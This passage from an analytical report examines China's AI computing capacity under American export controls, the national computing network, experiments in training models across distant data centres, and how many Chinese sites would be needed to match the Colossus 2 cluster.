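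ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e of rented chips therefore describes the situation before the rule, and the number in 2027 will depend heavily on enforcement. Rhodium Group calculates that strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales would raise the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold, leaving Chinese companies with about half the computing power they would otherwise have. That fits ChinaTalk's count, in which rented and smuggled chips make up 52% of the total, although the smuggled chips already in China would stay there. In Rhodium Group's other scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent through the large American cloud companies, and the advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to between three- and fivefold by 2030.

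## China's computing network and how far pooling can close the gap

The Chinese government is trying to get more work out of the country's chips by connecting its data centres. The "East Data, West Computing" programme dates from 2022 (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). Most demand for computing comes from the east, but the west has cheap wind, solar and hydroelectric power, so the programme encourages companies to build data centres there and send work to them. The government now wants a "national integrated computing power network" that customers can use as easily as the electricity grid.

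Such a network could keep more of China's chips busy. It is harder to say whether the network could also let a Chinese developer train models as large as those the biggest American sites can handle.

### The hubs and the fibre between them

The network has eight hubs, listed in the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Four are in populous regions: Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The hubs contain ten designated clusters of data centres and, by March 2026, had more than 80% of the country's AI computing power, according to CGTN (2026).

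Some of these places have grown quickly. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had over 110 exaflops, and it expects to pass 200 by the end of 2026. If all of that is AI computing power measured at 16 bits, 200 exaflops is about 200,000 H100e. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

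Delays between the hubs are short enough for many kinds of joint training. MIIT's plan called for direct links between hub clusters by 2025, with delays of at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports a delay of no more than 5 milliseconds between Inner Mongolia and Beijing, and over 70 transmission corridors between hubs and other important regions.

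Bandwidth is a bigger problem. *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs*, a June 2026 report by Xinwen Lianbo, the state broadcaster's main news programme, said that the fibre between east and west was struggling to keep pace with the growth in computing capacity. Telecoms companies are laying new cables with 16 times the capacity of the previous generation along high-speed railway lines.

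### What the network schedules

According to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), the network moves data and computing tasks to sites with suitable capacity. A scheduler is supposed to choose the site based on the task's urgency, budget and chip type. One official compares remote surgery to an ambulance in the emergency lane, and model training to a delivery truck that can wait. This is job scheduling, so a training job still runs at one site, even if that site is a thousand kilometres from the customer.

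China has not even finished the system for scheduling work across the network. A monitoring platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen covers 1,370 exaflops, which was 72% of China's AI computing power in spring 2026. The platform mainly shows how many chips each site has and how busy they are. In June the laboratory was still developing a control centre to assign large tasks across the network. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the country still had to work out whether it needs a single scheduling authority and how participants should share the income.

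A second national platform works as a marketplace. Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* reports that the platform had just over 1,000 business users and 100 suppliers in July 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 users, 200 suppliers and 2,000 computing products. These figures show growing interest but don't measure how much computing the users buy.

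Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) lists large-model training among the tasks the national platform can support. However, a scheduler can support training by finding one data centre with enough free chips, and none of these official accounts names a model that the network trained at several centres at once.

The government wants to make joint training easier. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) invited companies and institutes to work on 22 technologies by 2026. One, included because AI clusters were becoming more distributed, was equipment that sends 1.6 terabits per second on a single wavelength of light. Others were software to manage at least five computing centres together and a pool of AI centres covering more than five hubs. The notice did not require anyone to train a model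 jointly across several centres.

Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research institute in Nanjing, describes China's high-end computing power as scarce, mixed and scattered in its white paper on cross-region training, *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025). American export controls limit the supply of Nvidia chips, Chinese manufacturers make many incompatible designs, and local governments have spread chips across the country through their own building projects. In the institute's view, most "scheduling platforms" were just brokers that matched buyers with sellers, and computing power remained in many small, separate supplies instead of one shared pool.

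The white paper focuses mainly on helping ordinary companies adapt existing models, which, according to the paper, might take a few dozen chips for three days. This is a sensible use of scattered hardware, but it has little to do with matching the largest American training runs.

### The claim of 98% efficiency

In December 2025 China opened the Future Network Test Facility, also known as the China Environment for Network Innovation. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) reports that the facility has 55,000 km of fibre and connects 40 cities. The facility's director, Liu Yunjie, said that computing centres joined over the network, reportedly across about 2,000 km, reached 98% of the efficiency of a single centre.

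The headline exaggerates, because the facility is a research network that can host 4,096 trials at once. The length of its fibre does not indicate how many AI chips it connects, or how many of them have ever been used together on the same model.

The efficiency claim itself is plausible. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports Liu's figures for a model with 100 billion parameters as about 16 seconds per iteration and over 500,000 iterations, which comes to 93 days. A round trip over 2,000 km of fibre takes 20 milliseconds, or about 0.1% of each iteration, so latency is not an obstacle unless the chips have to wait for many round trips in sequence.

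Bandwidth matters more. If each site holds a full copy of the model, the gradient contains 1.6 terabits at 16 bits per parameter. When the transfer overlaps completely with computation, the sites need

$$\frac{1.6\ \text{terabits}}{16\ \text{seconds}} = 100\ \text{gigabits per second}.$$

If none of the exchange overlaps with computation, all of it has to fit into the 2% of lost time, about 0.32 seconds, which requires 5 terabits per second.

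The facility has demonstrated the lower speed by sending 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in 1.6 hours, or 100 gigabits per second. Tom's Hardware gives the same figure for each of the facility's channels, so one channel would be just enough with perfect overlap. Splitting the model's layers between the sites would need much less bandwidth.

We can learn little about large-scale training from the claim without knowing the number of chips. If the model trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, each of the 500,000 iterations would process 4 million tokens. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, about 375 H100s could do that in 16 seconds. Colossus 2 has roughly 3,000 times as much computing power as those 375 chips.

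### A test with 24 chips

The 98% probably comes from a test described in the white paper. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Liu as affiliated with Purple Mountain Laboratories, and the test also used fibre links of about 2,000 km. But its iterations took between 54 and 215 seconds, so it can't be the run with 16-second iterations.

The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 101 billion parameters on 24 Nvidia H20 GPUs, first in one cluster and then split between Qingyang and Hangzhou. They ran a single copy of the model as a six-stage pipeline, so only intermediate results, not gradients, had to cross the long link.

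| Setting | One cluster | Two clusters | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sequences per batch | 60.7 s | 68.4 s | 88.8% |
| 30 sequences, with computation and communication overlapping | – | 64.4 s | 94.3% |
| 128 sequences per batch | 210.4 s | 214.8 s | 98.0% |

The middle row compares the improved two-cluster run with a single-cluster run that lacked the same improvement, so its efficiency may be slightly too high. In the last row, the larger batch raises efficiency by spreading any fixed delay over more work. But the extra time also fell from 7.7 to 4.4 seconds even though four times as much data crossed the link, so some other condition probably changed too.

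Competing traffic slowed training far more than distance did. Adding it to the link raised the time per iteration from 68 seconds to 171. Turning on the "deterministic" network controls, which reserve capacity for each stream of data and send it on a fixed timetable, cut the time to 70 seconds. This is good evidence that Liu's kind of network helps on shared lines, though a developer with its own fibre, such as Microsoft, needs it less.

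The clusters in the test also had different owners, a problem that the big American companies rarely face. If half of a job starts in one cluster while the other half waits in a queue elsewhere, the first half's chips sit idle. The white paper's scheduler coordinates the queues so that all parts start together. In one trial, a job needed 24 chips and no single cluster had that many free, so the scheduler offered to split it between two. Another user took some of those chips before the job could start, so the scheduler stopped a lower-priority job to get them back.

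A final trial added four accelerator cards from the Chinese company Iluvatar to the 24 H20s. Output per card was 95% of that in the original single-cluster run. However, the mixed run had four pipeline stages instead of six, which by the usual formula reduces idle time from 25% to 17%. Mixing the chips therefore probably reduced output per card by more than 5%.

The combined rated speed of 24 H20s is less than that of four H100s. The test shows that the software works over a long distance, but not that it would work with thousands of chips.

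### Larger joint runs in China

China Telecom has tested more chips over shorter distances. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* describes a test on 1,024 GPUs linked by 120 km of fibre, with a model the size of GPT-3. The test used both data and pipeline parallelism and reached over 95% of the efficiency of a single site. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes another test, in which the company trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 500 km of fibre. The fibre looped between Beijing and Tianjin, which gives a realistic delay without placing the clusters 500 km apart.

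The start-up 0G, by contrast, used very slow links. It trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 GPUs over 1-gigabit-per-second connections, using a relative of DiLoCo called DiLoCoX. It advertises 357 times the throughput of an ordinary all-reduce, but all-reduce is a weak baseline at that speed because sending one gradient takes nearly half an hour.

*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most important Chinese run. Researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the National University of Defense Technology and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built the system and used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days. The run used nine clusters and up to 10,122 AI chips. Rated speeds per chip ranged from about 220 to 510 trillion operations per second across the clusters.

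The system works much like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model, and a central "parameter server" merges the updates without making faster clusters wait for slower ones.

In smaller tests, the model never learned properly when every cluster could simply send updates at any time. The new system therefore compares the size of each cluster's update with recent updates and discards any that is abnormally large. It also gives more weight to clusters that have processed more tokens.

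The system worked well enough for a production run, adding less than 6% to each cluster's training time. The clusters had 41 failures, 31 of them in one that had just opened, and there were six planned changes to which clusters were available. When the central controller failed, recovery took 44 minutes, but the clusters could keep training in the meantime.

The 6% covers only time, not any loss of model quality from training across separate clusters. The best evidence on quality comes from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 16 emulated clusters. It averaged 72.3 on three benchmarks, the same as with ordinary data parallelism, while synchronous DiLoCo averaged 68.8. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter model, but its scores on the knowledge test MMLU were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so very little can be concluded from them.

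This run is much larger than Google's published tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, and it shows that Chinese researchers can pool different types of chips for weeks. Still, the nine clusters' combined rated speed was about 3.3 exaflops, or 3,300 H100e. If every chip had worked for all 33 days at 40% of its rated speed, the run would have used $3.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP, less than two fifths of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Colossus 2 has over 300 times as much computing power as the nine clusters combined.

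### How many sites would match Colossus 2

Horinger, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in the United States. A developer would need about 14 sites of that size to match Colossus 2, assuming that linking them wasted no computing power.

Training apart does have a cost. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation from the DiLoCo experiments multiplies the necessary computation by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in the number of sites. With $k$ sites, the useful computing power is then

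$$\frac{k}{1.5^{\log_8 k}} \approx k^{0.805}$$

times that of one site. This reaches 14 when $k$ is about 27.

The table compares several assumptions. Its last column divides the total by ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China.

| Assumption | Sites like Horinger | Total H100e | Share of chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 14 | 1.1 million | 63% |
| Synchronous training at 96% efficiency, as in Nvidia's two-site test | 15 | 1.2 million | 68% |
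| Low-communication training, 1.25 times the computation per eightfold increase | 20 | 1.6 million | 90% |
| Low-communication training, 1.5 times the computation per eightfold increase | 27 | 2.2 million | 122% |

On the most pessimistic assumption, even all the AI chips in China would not be enough. That result is very rough, because the experiments behind it stopped at eight copies of much smaller models. The penalty of 1.25 comes from the largest model tested with eight copies, and longer training may reduce it further. But nobody has published a test with 20 sites, so unexpected problems could increase the penalty.

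Even the optimistic rows imply high costs. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion and can supply 170 megawatts to its computers. Fourteen such sites would cost about $90 billion and need 2.4 gigawatts, and 27 would cost $173 billion and need 4.6 gigawatts. By comparison, Colossus 2 probably draws about one gigawatt.

Most Chinese sites are also smaller than Horinger. A facility with 10,000 Huawei 910Cs has about 7,700 H100e, so matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 150 such facilities, even with no losses. Many sites have slower chips than the 910C, and all presumably have customers already.

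### Joining neighbours first

A developer could reduce the losses by treating a group of nearby data centres as one site. Around Huawei's campus at Horinger, more than 30 data centres were under construction within a three-kilometre radius in June 2026, according to Xinwen Lianbo. Data centres that close together could train a model synchronously and lose very little time. If Qingyang reaches 200,000 H100e, six places of that size would match Colossus 2 if pooling caused no losses, and about nine would match it under the larger DiLoCo penalty. Those nine would have 1.8 million H100e in total, compared with 2.2 million for the 27 separate sites.

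Within a hub, the fibre would be short and cheap, and the main obstacles are different owners and incompatible chips. If the government wanted very large training runs, persuading neighbouring owners to work together might help more than building faster links across the country. A company that has already promised its chips to customers would want a good price for taking part, and the national network still has no settled way to share the income even from much simpler jobs.

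### What pooling can't change

If China pooled all its chips without losses, it could put more computing power into one training run than Colossus 2 has. But American companies can pool their sites too. If both countries pooled everything, the United States would again have an advantage of about eight to one, based on the chips within its borders.

The comparison also assumes that China would take its chips away from everything else. Liu Wenqiang, of the China Center for Information Industry Development, expects AI computing power to approach 10,000 exaflops by 2030, with inference taking 85% of it, Xinhua reports. The remaining 15% would be about 1.5 million H100e, only slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. (Some of the inference could be rollouts for reinforcement learning, which would make the share for developing models larger.)

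Scattered chips can still handle rollouts, synthetic data generation and serving, which frees the best clusters for pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 98% of language-model jobs needed fewer than 100 chips. For those jobs, a good scheduler gives most of the benefit of pooling without linking sites.

### Training on chips rented abroad

Chinese developers have also been able to rent large clusters in other countries. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use the rented chips for large-scale training "due to latency requirements". A reader replied that latency is not a barrier and that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad probably matter more.

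The reader is right about latency, because the chips for a run inside one overseas data centre exchange data locally. Even a joint run between Malaysia and China would be possible in principle. Johor is about 4,500 km from Beijing, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds. If the two sites exchanged data once per six-second step, this delay would be less than 1% of the step time. ChinaTalk's objection would apply if each layer of a model were split between the two countries, but nobody would design a run that way.

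How much data-export rules matter depends on what the model is trained on. Pretraining uses mostly public text, which can be moved fairly quickly. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take up roughly 130 terabytes at four bytes each, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could send in 29 hours. The rules matter more for models that learn from private conversations, medical records or company documents. In some cases, a developer could pretrain abroad and do the later training on sensitive data in China.

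American rules now look like a much bigger obstacle than either. The November 2026 restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies count linked data centres together, so a developer can't get around them by pooling many small clusters. If the restrictions work as intended, they will remove some of the best sites Chinese developers could use for a large training run.

### Building larger clusters instead

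China is also putting more chips in one place. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the computer maker Sugon showed the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the first Chinese-made AI cluster with 100,000 chips. Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, one of several "supernodes" that join many chips directly instead of connecting ordinary servers through a network. A national computing node for scientific research grew from 30,000 to 60,000 Chinese-made chips between February and April 2026, according to China Services Info.

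The Dawning 8000's count of 100,000 chips can be misleading, because China Daily doesn't name the chip. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, the system would have 77,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger. If they were like the Hygon chips in ChinaTalk's count, which come from another Chinese manufacturer, it would have only 17,000. Colossus 2 has at least 14 times as much computing power in either case.

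A large cluster allows any training method, has one owner and usually uses one type of chip. But Li, Chen and colleagues calculate that a network for 10,000 chips needs about 400 switches, while ten separate clusters of 1,000 need 240. They add that smaller clusters are easier to power and cool, and easier to fill with the ordinary jobs that make up most of the demand.

Electricity is the main reason for pooling in the United States, but it seems less of a constraint in China. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile alone has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres and is building parks of around a gigawatt. China has more trouble getting fast chips than electricity, and where it puts them is partly a choice. The official figure for China's AI computing power grew by about 1,540 exaflops in the year to September 2026, equivalent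 to 1.6 million H100s. Even if better counting explains part of that rise, China may have added enough chips in one year to match Colossus 2, but spread them over many owners and places.

Concentrating future chips on large campuses would therefore avoid many of the problems of pooling old ones. Horinger could grow to as many as 50 buildings, according to one unconfirmed report cited by Epoch AI. If each held 40,000 H100e, as the newest one does, the campus would reach 2 million H100e.

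The confirmed plans are far smaller. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100e by February 2028. If the largest American site keeps doubling its computing power every seven months, it will have about 4.5 million H100e by then. Matching it would take 32 Horingers instead of 14, not counting any computing power lost in linking them.
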